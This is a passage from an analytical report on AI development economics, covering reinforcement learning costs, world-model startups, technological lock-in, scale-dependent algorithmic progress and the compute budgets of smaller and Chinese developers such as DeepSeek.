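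Scaling up reinforcement learning was cheap while it made up a tiny share of training costs. When it costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase adds about 9% to the total cost of training. When the two cost the same, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought that xAI had reached that point with Grok 4, and the DeepMind survey suggests that others now have too. Small developers with a decent pretrained model could once add reasoning for little extra money, but matching the leaders' reinforcement learning may now cost them about as much as matching their pretraining.

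Ord expected progress from compute to slow down as a result. That forecast has held up poorly, mainly because he thought pretraining had stalled, but OpenAI's pretraining loss has since fallen faster than before. His arithmetic also assumes a fixed training method, whereas Khatri and colleagues found that a better method can raise the score at which a model's performance levels off.

More recent measurements suggest that the returns are also hard to predict. Khatri and colleagues tested their curves mainly on problems like those used in training. Cheng and colleagues trained two open-weight models, Qwen and Gemma, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems and tested them on a wider range of tasks. Both models got better at mathematics, but on many other kinds of task one model's score rose while the other's fell. Curves fitted early in a run also predicted later results better for some subjects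 than for others. Shen and colleagues couldn't determine the ceiling with the compute they had. A big reinforcement learning run is therefore riskier for a developer than a pretraining run, and rich companies can afford more failed runs.

When reasoning models first appeared, some people expected them to make it easier for smaller developers to compete. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, predicted that gains from inference would depend more on new algorithms than on hardware. They thought the end of model scaling would let large companies, startups and academics compete on fairly even terms. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expected many more companies to produce frontier models if pretraining stopped being the main source of progress.

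Pretraining didn't break down, so nobody has really tested those predictions. Still, reinforcement learning and inference now matter much more than they did in 2024, and the same few companies lead. Narayanan and colleagues were right that inference would help unevenly. They found that when a program picks the best of a model's many attempts at a coding task, even slight flaws in the program can cause results to get worse after about ten attempts.

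AI development has split into several paths only in a weak sense. Developers divide their budgets differently among pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference, and they build models of very different sizes. But they are all making the same kind of system, and the leading firms can pay for every variant at once.

### Where the money and the researchers go

Investors have put a lot of money into approaches that would replace the recipe, which is the stronger sense of a split. The table sets the amounts raised by five startups against the roughly $50 billion OpenAI plans to spend on compute in 2026.

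| Startup | Approach | Money raised | OpenAI would spend this in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffable Intelligence | Reinforcement learning without human data | $1.1 billion | 8 days |
| AMI Labs | World models (JEPA) | Over $1 billion | About a week |
| World Labs | World models (3D scenes) | About $1 billion | About a week |
| Odyssey | World models (interactive video) | $310 million | 2 days |
| Unreasonable Labs | Neurosymbolic AI | $13.5 million | Less than 3 hours |

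Together, the startups have raised about $3.4 billion, equal to 25 days of OpenAI's compute budget. Roughly half of that budget probably goes to serving customers, so the same money would cover about 50 days of OpenAI's research compute. But the startups also have to pay salaries from it and make it last for years.

Ineffable's $1.1 billion seed round was Europe's largest, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026). Half of that money would rent 21,000 to 42,000 H100 chips for a year, at $1.50 to $3 an hour each. That is far more than any university has for a single project, but only 1–2.5% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. In June Ineffable agreed to use Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips through Google Cloud, according to *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026). Google, which owns one of the leading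 AI laboratories, will therefore earn money from a company that wants to overtake it.

Other large firms have invested in companies pursuing the alternatives or agreed to buy them. Amazon and the investment arms of Nvidia and AMD backed Odyssey, according to The Irish Times' *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (2026). In September AMD, which makes AI chips, agreed to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion in shares, as Oreskovic (2026) reported in *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li*. World Labs (2026) said it agreed to the sale because it needed to scale up and get "closer to the hardware". It also promised widely accessible open models, which could help small developers if AMD follows through. Still, one of the best-funded companies pursuing an alternative decided within about two years that it would do better as part of a large chip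 company.

Researchers are moving too. Four of the six "cofounders" who joined Ineffable this year had worked with Silver at DeepMind, Kahn reports. Rich Sutton has started Oak Lab to build AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). Thore Graepel, who helped create AlphaGo, has founded Metis Reasoning in London. One of his co-founders complains that the arguments today's models produce "basically can't be trusted" (Constantin, 2026, *Metis Reasoning*). Louis Castricato, who had studied language models for over seven years, left his doctorate to build world models because he felt that only applications remained (O'Brien, 2026, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*).

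Funding is a poor measure of results, though, and "world model" is a loose label. AMI Labs' own chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted in March that within six months every company would call itself a world model to raise money. *What are AI 'world models'* (Chang, 2026) found little agreement on what one should be. The products are at an early stage, and Ineffable doesn't have one. Atlas can make up to a minute of high-resolution video and rebuild a place in 3D from a few photographs, but it doesn't compete with a language model for most work. Oliver Cameron, who co-founded Odyssey, told Transformer that current world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents".

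### Do the alternatives have scaling laws?

GPT-2 was also unimpressive by today's standards, but it mattered because it improved predictably with scale. An alternative approach that does the same would be better evidence of a split.

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) trained a family of JEPA world models for robots, with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters, on 23 public data collections covering 12 kinds of robot. Each model was given a robot's camera recordings and the actions that came next, and predicted the embeddings of the following nine steps. The error was the average distance between the predicted and actual embeddings in scenes that weren't in the training data.

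The team fitted several curves to the models with up to 2 billion parameters and checked which curve best predicted the two larger ones. With an ordinary scaling law, the exponent on real-robot data was 0.151, strikingly close to the 0.155 for language. But a curve whose exponent changes with compute made much better predictions:

L(C) = E + A · C^(α − γ ln C)

E is the error that remains however much compute the developer adds. With the fitted values for real robots (α = 1.91 and γ = 0.0231), increasing compute from 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP removes about 58% of the reducible error, compared with 30% for a tenfold increase in the language-model formula. However, the largest model's error is already close to the minimum possible with the current data and training method. The data included only 6,692 hours of recorded robot actions, and collecting more is slow and expensive.

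New skills appeared in simulation as compute grew. The costs below use Denain and Wu's chip prices and utilisation rates, which may be optimistic for robot video.

| Skill | Compute at which it appears | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the arm to a given position | 10²⁰ FLOP | $120–$560 |
| Doing so while holding an object | 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP | $360–$1,700 |
| Reaching around an obstacle | 10²¹ FLOP | $1,200–$5,600 |
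| Pushing an object towards a target | 10²² FLOP | $12,000–$56,000 |

The largest run used 9.5 × 10²² FLOP, about one five-thousandth of Grok 4's compute, and would cost about $110,000 to $530,000. A university could afford that, and Zholus and colleagues describe the result as the largest JEPA predictor so far. The cost estimate leaves out failed experiments, the robots, and the separate image encoder that Meta had already trained. Even so, a leading model in a young approach can be cheap to train.

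On a real robot arm, the largest model grasped objects in 67% of attempts and lifted them in 50%, but completed a pick-and-place task in only 27%. A rival called π0.5, which adapts a vision-and-language model to control robots, completed the pick-and-place task in 53% of attempts, but grasped objects in only 5% and never lifted them. The comparison is loose, because one system received a picture of the goal and the other a written instruction. But even in robotics, where the case against language models is strongest, the alternative hasn't clearly outperformed them.

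The team also had to work to find the scaling law. With its first training method, a 300-million-parameter model beat a billion-parameter one at reaching around an obstacle. Larger models reliably did better only after the team trained them to predict ten steps ahead instead of two. Models built on an older image encoder never scaled predictably. Other approaches that seem unable to scale may therefore just need a better training method.

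World models can also use more inference compute. A planner can test more action sequences or look further ahead, and *DeepJEPA* (2026) describes a third option, in which the model refines each prediction several times before using it. Extra refinement doesn't automatically lead to better actions, so the hard part is deciding which predictions to refine further.

There is less evidence that the other alternatives scale predictably. Reinforcement learning from scratch does in board games such as Hex and Connect Four, but nobody seems to have published a scaling law for the open-ended learning that Silver and Sutton propose, or for neurosymbolic systems. World Labs says that Atlas gets better with more training compute and expects this to continue, but the company is describing its own product.

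A scaling law helps an approach but has mixed effects on small developers. It gives investors reason to expect that a bigger training run will produce a better model, and bigger runs usually follow. For world models, the shortage of robot data may delay these runs.

### Why a field can stay on one path

Even if one of these approaches is better than language models, it could still lose to them. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), by the economist W. Brian Arthur, shows how this can happen when technologies become more useful as more people adopt them.

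In one of Arthur's examples, technology A is worth 10 to its first user and 20 once 100 people have adopted it. Technology B is worth 4 at first and 34 after 100 adoptions. The first person chooses A, which makes A slightly better for the second person, who also chooses it. Everyone ends up with A, although B would have overtaken it after 30 adoptions.

Arthur's main model has two kinds of people, who arrive in random order. R-types naturally prefer A, and S-types prefer B. Each earlier adopter of a technology makes it more valuable, by r to an R-type and by s to an S-type:

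| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | a_R + r · n_A | b_R + r · n_B |
| S-type | a_S + s · n_A | b_S + s · n_B |

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers who have already adopted each technology. At first, everyone follows their own taste. But if A gets far enough ahead, even S-types will choose it, and from then on B gains no new users. This happens when:

n_A − n_B > (b_S − a_S) / s

B wins for good under the matching condition, n_B − n_A > (a_R − b_R) / r.

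Suppose one camp prefers language models and the other prefers world models, and each values its favourite 10 points more than the alternative. Each earlier adopter of an approach adds half a point to its value. The field then locks in once one approach leads by more than 20 adopters. If arrivals are random, each approach is equally likely to win, and lock-in takes around 400 arrivals on average. If each adopter adds a full point instead, a lead of just over 10 is enough, and lock-in takes around 100 arrivals. Stronger benefits from adoption therefore make lock-in happen sooner and the result depend more on luck. Without such benefits, the field never locks in.

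Sara Hooker described one source of these benefits in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), arguing that a research idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, whether or not it is the best idea. Researchers had worked out most of the basics of deep neural networks by the end of the 1980s, but the computers of the time ran them badly. The networks came into wide use only after researchers started running them on graphics chips designed for video games. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team got similar results with a handful of graphics chips.

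The transformer has the advantage today because chipmakers design for it, programmers have tuned their software to it, and thousands of engineers know how to train it. World models share much of this advantage because most of them are transformers too. Arthur's model can include this sharing. If each adopter of one technology also gives the other a fraction f of the same benefit, the lead needed for lock-in is divided by (1 − f). With f at 0.8, the lead in the example rises from 20 to 100, so both approaches can survive for much longer. Brain-inspired chips and symbolic programs with a lot of branching logic share less with today's systems, so it is much harder for them to compete.

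Investors can also plan ahead, unlike the adopters in Arthur's model. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) that people who expect a technology to become better can profit by paying for its early, unattractive stage. In Arthur's first example, a sponsor who wanted everyone to use B from the start would need to pay early users about 60 points in total to make up for what they lost by not choosing A. If 100 people had already adopted A, the sponsor would need to pay about 430 points. Backing an alternative gets more expensive the longer everyone waits, but a rich enough sponsor can still do it. The billion-dollar funding rounds for world models and reinforcement learning look a lot like this kind of sponsorship.

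Lock-in is also hard to prove. If language models are the best approach available, researchers and money will gather around them just as they would under lock-in. The dominance of language models is therefore no evidence either way, and anyone who claims that a better path exists has to show results from it.

### How varied AI research is

*A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), by Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos, measured the variety of topics in AI papers on a large public archive. It found that variety had stopped growing in the preceding years, even though the number of papers had risen rapidly. Research involving companies was less varied than academic research and had more influence. Company researchers concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power.

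That study predates ChatGPT. *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research* (2023), by Rajiv Movva and colleagues, examines what happened next, using nearly 17,000 papers. Half of the first authors on language-model papers in 2023 were newcomers from other areas of computer science. Arthur's model predicts this kind of movement, since people in it leave their preferred approach once another is far enough ahead. But many newcomers brought different questions, especially about the effects of language models on society, so the research may have become more varied in its topics while relying more heavily on one technology.

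Neither study covers the rush into world models since 2025. That rush doesn't yet amount to a split in how companies build the most capable general systems. The strongest case for a split is in robotics, where world models have a published scaling law and language models have an obvious weakness. This is probably the best time for a university to start working on world models, because it can still train one as large as the biggest of its kind for less than a million dollars. That has been impossible with language models for years.

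## Do better algorithms help small developers as much as large ones?

World models are cheap to train partly because their field is young. A university or small company that wants a general-purpose system still needs a language model, so it depends on better algorithms to bring the cost down. The convergence argument assumes that algorithmic progress stretches a $1,000 budget by the same factor as a billion-dollar one. Recent studies suggest that this is true of many small improvements but probably not of the biggest ones.

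### Cheaper for everyone, further for the leader

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of falling training costs. The access effect is that more people can afford to reach a given level of performance. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. The performance effect is that the same money buys a better model, which helps rich developers too.

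They illustrate the two effects with a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. Their example has no figures, so this version assumes the three can spend $1 billion, $10 million and $10,000 on a training run. It also assumes that a model with some useful ability, Capability X, costs $10 billion to train at first, and that better chips and algorithms divide that cost by 3.92 each year, the rate in the convergence model.

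| Year | Cost of training a model with Capability X | Who can afford it | Large investor's budget, as a multiple of that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | Nobody | 0.1 |
| 1.7 | $1 billion | The large investor | 1 |
| 5.1 | $10 million | The company as well | 100 |
| 10.1 | $10,000 | All three | 100,000 |

After ten years, the individual can train a model that nobody could afford at the start. But the large investor had Capability X to itself for more than three years. It can now use 100,000 times as much effective compute as X requires, because its budget is 100,000 times the individual's.

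Pilz and colleagues expect large investors to keep discovering new abilities first, except on tasks where performance has a ceiling. One such task is reading handwritten digits, which programs have done with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s.

The example also assumes constant budgets and equal access to methods, but leading firms raise their budgets fastest and publish less than they used to. OpenAI described the design and training data of GPT-2 in 2019, but revealed almost nothing about those aspects of GPT-4 in 2023. Even a method that everyone knows may work much better for developers who can afford large training runs.

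### Methods that need scale

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tried to separate methods that work at any scale from methods that need a lot of compute. They measured each method by its compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method needs to reach a given level of performance, divided by the compute the new method needs. A gain of 2 means the new method needs half as much compute. A scale-independent method has about the same gain in small and large runs. A scale-dependent method has a large gain in large runs but does little in small ones, or makes them worse.

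They used published results to estimate the gains from seven methods, then tested five of those methods on two small models built like GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters.

| Method | What it does | Gain estimated from published results | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
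| Rotary embeddings | Encode how far apart two tokens are | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Moves data around the chip more efficiently | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Those three together | | | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Saves memory when the model runs | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Compares each token with only some of the earlier ones | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Mixture of experts | Sends each token through only part of the network | 7–11 | Not tested | Not tested |
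| Transformer | Processes all the tokens of a passage in parallel | 20–50 | Not tested | Not tested |

Sanderson and colleagues classify the last four methods, which include all those with large gains, as scale-dependent. As they expected, sparse attention roughly doubled the compute the smaller model needed but hardly raised it for the larger one. Neither sparse attention nor multi-query attention produced a clear gain at either size, though, so the claim that they help at much larger scales depends on other people's results. The figures are also questionable, because the reported gains for both methods on the larger model are below 1, even though both ended with a slightly lower loss than the unmodified version, which should mean a gain above 1.

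The combined gain from the scale-independent methods fell from about 3.5 to 1.8 when the model roughly doubled in size, though their name suggests it should have stayed about the same. If that decline continued, these methods would help small developers more than large ones. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the team stopped each run after 50,000 steps, while a full run of the larger model takes about 600,000.

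A method can also save money without reducing the number of FLOP. FlashAttention cut the training time of the larger model from 484 minutes to 320, so a university that rents chips by the hour would pay about a third less for that training run.

A company with far fewer chips than the leaders can still benefit from scale-dependent methods if its own training runs are large. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, a mixture of experts, in about 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta used 30.8 million, on better chips, to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, which performed about as well or slightly worse. This comparison combines the effects of several improvements.

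### Where a 22,000-fold gain came from

The convergence model takes its rate of algorithmic progress, 2.8-fold a year, from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who also estimated that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the individual improvements that add up to this gain. Their results weaken one of the main assumptions of the meek models paper, which several of them co-wrote.

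Researchers started with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced its modern components with older ones, one at a time. Most of the modern components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplying all the individual gains, including the switch to transformers, gives a 21.7-fold gain, but a direct comparison of the modern transformer with its predecessor showed only a 7.9-fold gain. The improvements overlap, so studies that multiply them exaggerate progress.

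Three other improvements were hard to test at this size, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other research: 2 for mixture of experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 still to be explained.

Their answer is that the largest improvements are scale-dependent. Before transformers, leading language models used the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads text one token at a time. The team trained both kinds at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs, and fitted a scaling law to each:

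LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 · C^(−0.093)

The transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal shows how much compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer trained with C FLOP. Dividing that by C gives the transformer's gain:

G(C) = k · C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ k · C^0.39

Here k is a constant. With these exponents, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. Within the range the team tested, the gain was 7.9 at a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 at a reducible loss of 2.5.

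The other scale-dependent change was Hoffmann's 2022 correction to the advice on how to balance model size against the amount of training text. Following the old advice wasted little compute in small runs but more as runs grew. The correction improved compute efficiency by a calculated factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the team's figure for a typical notable model in 2023.

At that scale, moving to transformers gives an estimated gain of 352 times. Multiplying this by 3.7, and by 2.6 for the scale-independent improvements, gives a total of roughly 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, which turns the product into a sum, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that total (ln(1,309) / ln(3,360) = 0.88). A factor of about 6.5 remains unexplained, and better data might account for some of it.

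The weak point is the extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls it heroic, because the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP and the conclusions concern runs about 100,000 times larger. The result also depends heavily on the gap between the two exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues varied that gap by 25% in either direction, holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP constant, the total ranged from 485 to about 36,000. Almost nobody has tried to train very large LSTMs, so better settings might make their curve steeper. The total is therefore very uncertain, but the two scale-dependent changes account for more than half of it in most versions of the calculation.

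### What a steeper curve does to each builder

A steeper scaling law lowers everyone's loss, but it also widens the relative gap in loss between builders with less compute and those with more. The table uses the two fitted exponents to compare three builders with a leader at the scale of Grok 4. It extends the curves far beyond the data, so it is only an illustration.

| Builder | Compute, relative to the leader | Extra reducible loss if all use LSTMs | Extra reducible loss if all use transformers |
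|---|---|---|---|
| Company | One tenth | 17% | 24% |
| University, with a run the size of Apertus | One eightieth | 34% | 50% |
| Small team, with a run of 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP (about $1,000) | Less than a millionth | 161% | 279% |

(The 43% given earlier for a company with a tenth of the compute comes from Hoffmann's exponent, which his team fitted to larger models and different data.)

In absolute terms, the company's gap to the leader shrinks from about 0.11 to 0.07, because with transformers both have much less loss left to remove. So the same improvement can narrow the gap between two developers by one measure while widening it by another.

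Scale-dependent methods can also greatly widen access to capable systems. Switching to transformers cut the compute needed to reach a reducible loss of 3.4 by a factor of 7.9, and the compute needed to reach 2.5, which is better performance, by a factor of 29. Developers have to train at a large enough scale to benefit, but that scale may be well within a university's reach.

The "small" runs in these experiments are tiny. At the chip prices Denain and Wu assume, a run of 10¹⁸ FLOP costs between $1 and $6. A run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, where the reconstructed gain reaches 3,360, costs about $16,000 to $73,000. Universities can afford that, and Apertus used nearly 500 times as much compute. The finding that algorithms have helped small runs by less than a factor of 100 therefore applies more to a hobbyist's experiments than to a serious university project.

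For universities and smaller companies today, it matters more whether newer methods keep getting better between 10²⁴ FLOP and the leaders' 10²⁶ or more. There is little public evidence on this. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies of mixture-of-experts models, one estimating a gain of 7 at 10²² FLOP and the other a gain of 20 at 10²⁰. The estimates differ widely, but both studies found that the gain grows with compute, which would make mixture-of-experts another scale-dependent improvement. The same article suggests that reinforcement learning for reasoning may be scale-dependent too, since a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reinforce its successes, but nobody has measured this cleanly.

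### Better data may favour small runs

Data is the most promising exception. In Patel and Han's experiments, which used up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of published improvements to model design and training, from 2019 to 2025, produced a 3.7-fold gain, while six years of improvements to public datasets produced a 12-fold gain. Combining the newest design with the newest data gave an overall gain of 1.57-fold a year, about half the usual estimate.

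The datasets improved partly because researchers learned to filter out poor text. Patel and Han think filtering may matter less for large models, which can absorb almost anything, than for small ones, which have little capacity to waste. Strict filtering might also leave so little text that a large model has to be trained on the same pages dozens of times. Forethought cites a study that found filtering helps small training runs but eventually hurts large ones.

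If that is right, a carefully filtered public dataset helps a university more than it helps a leading firm, and costs the university nothing. However, Patel and Han tested their models on fairly easy multiple-choice questions, and most of the datasets they compared were selections from the same web crawl. More careful filtering can't keep producing gains forever, and leading firms also pay for new data that nobody else has.

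The scale of a developer's experiments also affects which better methods it discovers. A laboratory that tried sparse attention only on Sanderson's smaller model would have concluded that it doubled the cost of training, and might have dropped the idea. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some methods could look bad in every small experiment but still be useful in a large one. A firm that can run tests at 10²³ FLOP will find more of these methods than a group that stops at 10¹⁹, even if their ideas are equally good.

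### Evidence from 809 released models

Experiments with tiny models can control for everything except the thing that matters most, which is size. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, took the opposite approach and studied 809 models that developers had released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted this equation to each model's score, y, on MMLU-Pro:

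ln(y / (1 − y)) = β0 + β · log₁₀(C) + period + company + remainder

The left side is the score in log-odds, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The first two terms on the right give the effect of training compute. The period term measures progress that all developers share, and the company term measures how consistently one developer does better than others with the same compute. The remainder is specific to each model. The estimate for β is 0.79, so ten times more compute would raise a model's score from 30% to about 49%.

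Dividing any of the other terms by β and raising 10 to the result converts that term into a saving in compute. For shared progress between early 2023 and late 2024, the saving is 10^(0.69/0.79), or a factor of 7.5. That is roughly threefold a year, close to the rate in the convergence model.

They then compared the best model near the start of the period with the best near the end, and did the same for the smallest models from major developers that scored at least 15%. The table gives the rounded contributions in log-odds.

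| | Best model | Smallest model scoring at least 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | Llama 2 70B, 30.2% | Google's Flan-UL2, 16.6% |
| Later model | GPT-4.5, 84.6% | Nvidia's Minitron 4B, 18.0% |
| Change in compute | About 5,000 times more | 50 times less |
| Contribution of compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Contribution of shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Contribution of the company's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
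| Contribution specific to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, compute alone more than accounts for the improvement. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of frontier performance to compute. At the modest fixed level of performance, shared progress and company methods made up for a 50-fold cut in compute, or close to 8,000-fold when smaller developers are included.

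Both halves of the table have problems. The compute figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is a website's estimate and looks far too high. Epoch AI's most generous assumptions about the run's chips, duration and efficiency give about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With that lower figure, compute would contribute about 2.2 instead of 2.9, which is still most of the total change of 2.5. The team also repeated the analysis without that website's estimates, and compute was still the main contributor.

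The 50-fold saving needs a bigger qualification, because the table counts only the compute for the last step in making Minitron 4B. Nvidia cut down a larger model, then trained what was left on the larger model's outputs. Training the larger model took around 7 × 10²³ FLOP, several times more than Flan-UL2. So a small developer could copy this saving only if somebody else had already paid for a large model and let others use it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* similarly attributes most of the fall in the cost of running models to distillation.

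Every major developer in the study got more out of its compute than the typical small developer, although the estimates for several, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are too imprecise to be sure. Microsoft's advantage was about 60-fold, while DeepSeek's was only 2.3-fold. Microsoft is known for its small Phi models, which it trained on a lot of synthetic text, and the figures also leave out the compute that other models used to write such text. Even within a single company, models near the top of the efficiency range got about 41 times as much from their compute as models near the bottom, so training a good small model takes skill as well as money.

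The team also divided 122 models from major developers into a larger half and a smaller half. The same formula gives a gain from shared progress of about 51-fold for the larger models and 1.7-fold for the smaller ones, which is consistent with progress that depends on scale. But the estimate for the smaller models is so imprecise that a tenfold gain is also possible, and the estimate for the larger models may be inflated because extra compute raised their scores less.

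Mertens and colleagues rely mainly on one test of academic knowledge, although a second test, in mathematics, gave similar results. They left out reasoning models, and their data end in March 2025, so their analysis misses most of the period in which developers spent heavily on reinforcement learning.

### The convergence model with slower progress

In the convergence model, algorithmic progress is 2.8-fold a year for both developers. Lowering the rate only for the developer with a fixed $1,000 budget shows how much this assumption matters. At small scale, Gundlach and colleagues found a gain of at most 100-fold over 11 years, or about 1.5-fold a year.

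That is probably too pessimistic for this developer. They found gains of less than 100-fold in runs of around 10¹⁵ FLOP, but $1,000 buys 10²⁰ FLOP in the model's first year. Their figures are about 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP and 3,360-fold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Interpolating between them gives roughly 570-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP, or 1.8-fold a year. Forethought, using an earlier version of the same research, calculates that algorithmic efficiency at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP doubled about every 13 months, which is 1.9-fold a year.

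The formula from Gundlach and colleagues' paper on meek models needs only one change. In the term for the small developer, 3.92 (the product of 1.4 and 2.8) becomes 2.1 or 2.52:

Gap(t) = 0.850 · [2.1^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t)]

| Small developer's algorithmic progress | Largest gap in loss | Gap in year 10 | Gap in year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold a year (original) | 0.20, in year 3.3 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
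| 1.8-fold a year | 0.31, in year 3.9 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 1.5-fold a year | 0.37, in year 4.3 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

At the slowest rate, the gap in year ten is nearly three times as large as in the original model, and it takes about 20 years to shrink to the size the original model predicts for year ten. Convergence still happens, but 20 years is a long time in AI, and a policy or business plan based on the original model would be badly wrong.

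These figures are only illustrative. The small developer's rate of progress should rise over time, because better chips give it 29 times as many FLOP after ten years, which lets it use methods that didn't work at its original scale. The leader might also progress faster than 2.8-fold a year if it keeps its best methods secret.

Even the average rate is uncertain. Epoch AI collected estimates whose error bars run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and the collection's author gives a best guess of tenfold, including later stages of training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 tests into a single measure and estimated sixfold, with a range of 1 to 50. It assumed that progress is the same at every scale because there was too little data to check. If both developers improved sixfold a year, the gap in year ten would be only about 0.03. A fast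 average rate therefore helps small developers a great deal, but only if they improve at that rate too.

### Matching the best model and reaching a fixed level

Better algorithms are very unlikely to let a small developer match the best model if the leaders can use them too. A scale-independent improvement leaves the ratio between their effective compute budgets unchanged, and a scale-dependent one increases it. Data filtering might narrow the gap somewhat, but no published gain from filtering comes close to offsetting a university's 80-fold disadvantage in compute, let alone a small team's. A company with a tenth of the leaders' compute is in a much better position because its runs are large enough for almost any known method to work. It therefore loses little from scale-dependence, and its main concern is methods it doesn't know.

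Better algorithms clearly help developers reach a fixed level of capability, and scale-dependence mainly affects how long they have to wait. In the example with three actors, the company could train a model with Capability X after 5.1 years and the individual after 10.1. If algorithms improved only 1.8-fold a year at their budgets, the waits would be about 7.5 and 15 years, and at 1.5-fold a year they would be about 9 and 19. The individual is more likely than the company to face these longer waits, because the evidence of slow progress comes from very small training runs.

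The same delay would make limits on training compute more effective. One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. Its supporters also want to restrict research on algorithms, because they expect the compute needed for any given capability to fall threefold a year. Forethought argues that if most algorithmic progress has depended on training runs getting larger, a cap would itself slow that progress and reduce the need to restrict research. Sanderson and colleagues' results suggest that a cap wouldn't stop progress completely, since layer normalisation and rotary embeddings greatly reduced the compute needed to train even a 50-million-parameter model.

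## Can a developer with a tenth of the compute keep up by copying?

The leading companies keep many of their best training methods secret. A company with about a tenth of their compute can try to work those methods out itself, or it can train its models on text from the leaders' models. Most companies in this position are Chinese. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI.

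### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests. News reports put its training cost at under $6 million, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in a day as investors wondered whether AI needed so many chips.

The number came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model it later turned into R1. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. That covers V3's pretraining, further training on long documents, and a little post-training (training done after pretraining). DeepSeek said plainly that it had left out all earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries and the cost of turning V3 into R1, which DeepSeek later put at $294,000.

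$5.6 million was a realistic price for one training run, but many readers took it for the price of the whole project. At the companies Denain and Wu studied, final runs made up about 10–23% of research compute. If DeepSeek's share was similar, compute for the whole project cost $25 million to $58 million, which is about 1% or less of the $5 billion OpenAI spent in 2024.

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and R1 took 4 × 10²⁴. It also offers a speculative guess that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as much as R1. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after the first version of o1, so R1 is close to a pure case of a developer following with a tenth of the compute.

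### Larger models on modest budgets

The Chinese companies' models have grown a lot since then. The costs below use Denain and Wu's chip prices, except for V3's, which is DeepSeek's own figure.

| Model | Released | Parameters (used for each token) | Pretraining compute | Cost of that compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion (37 billion) | 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $5.6 million |
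| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 1 trillion (32 billion) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $7–33 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $12–55 million |
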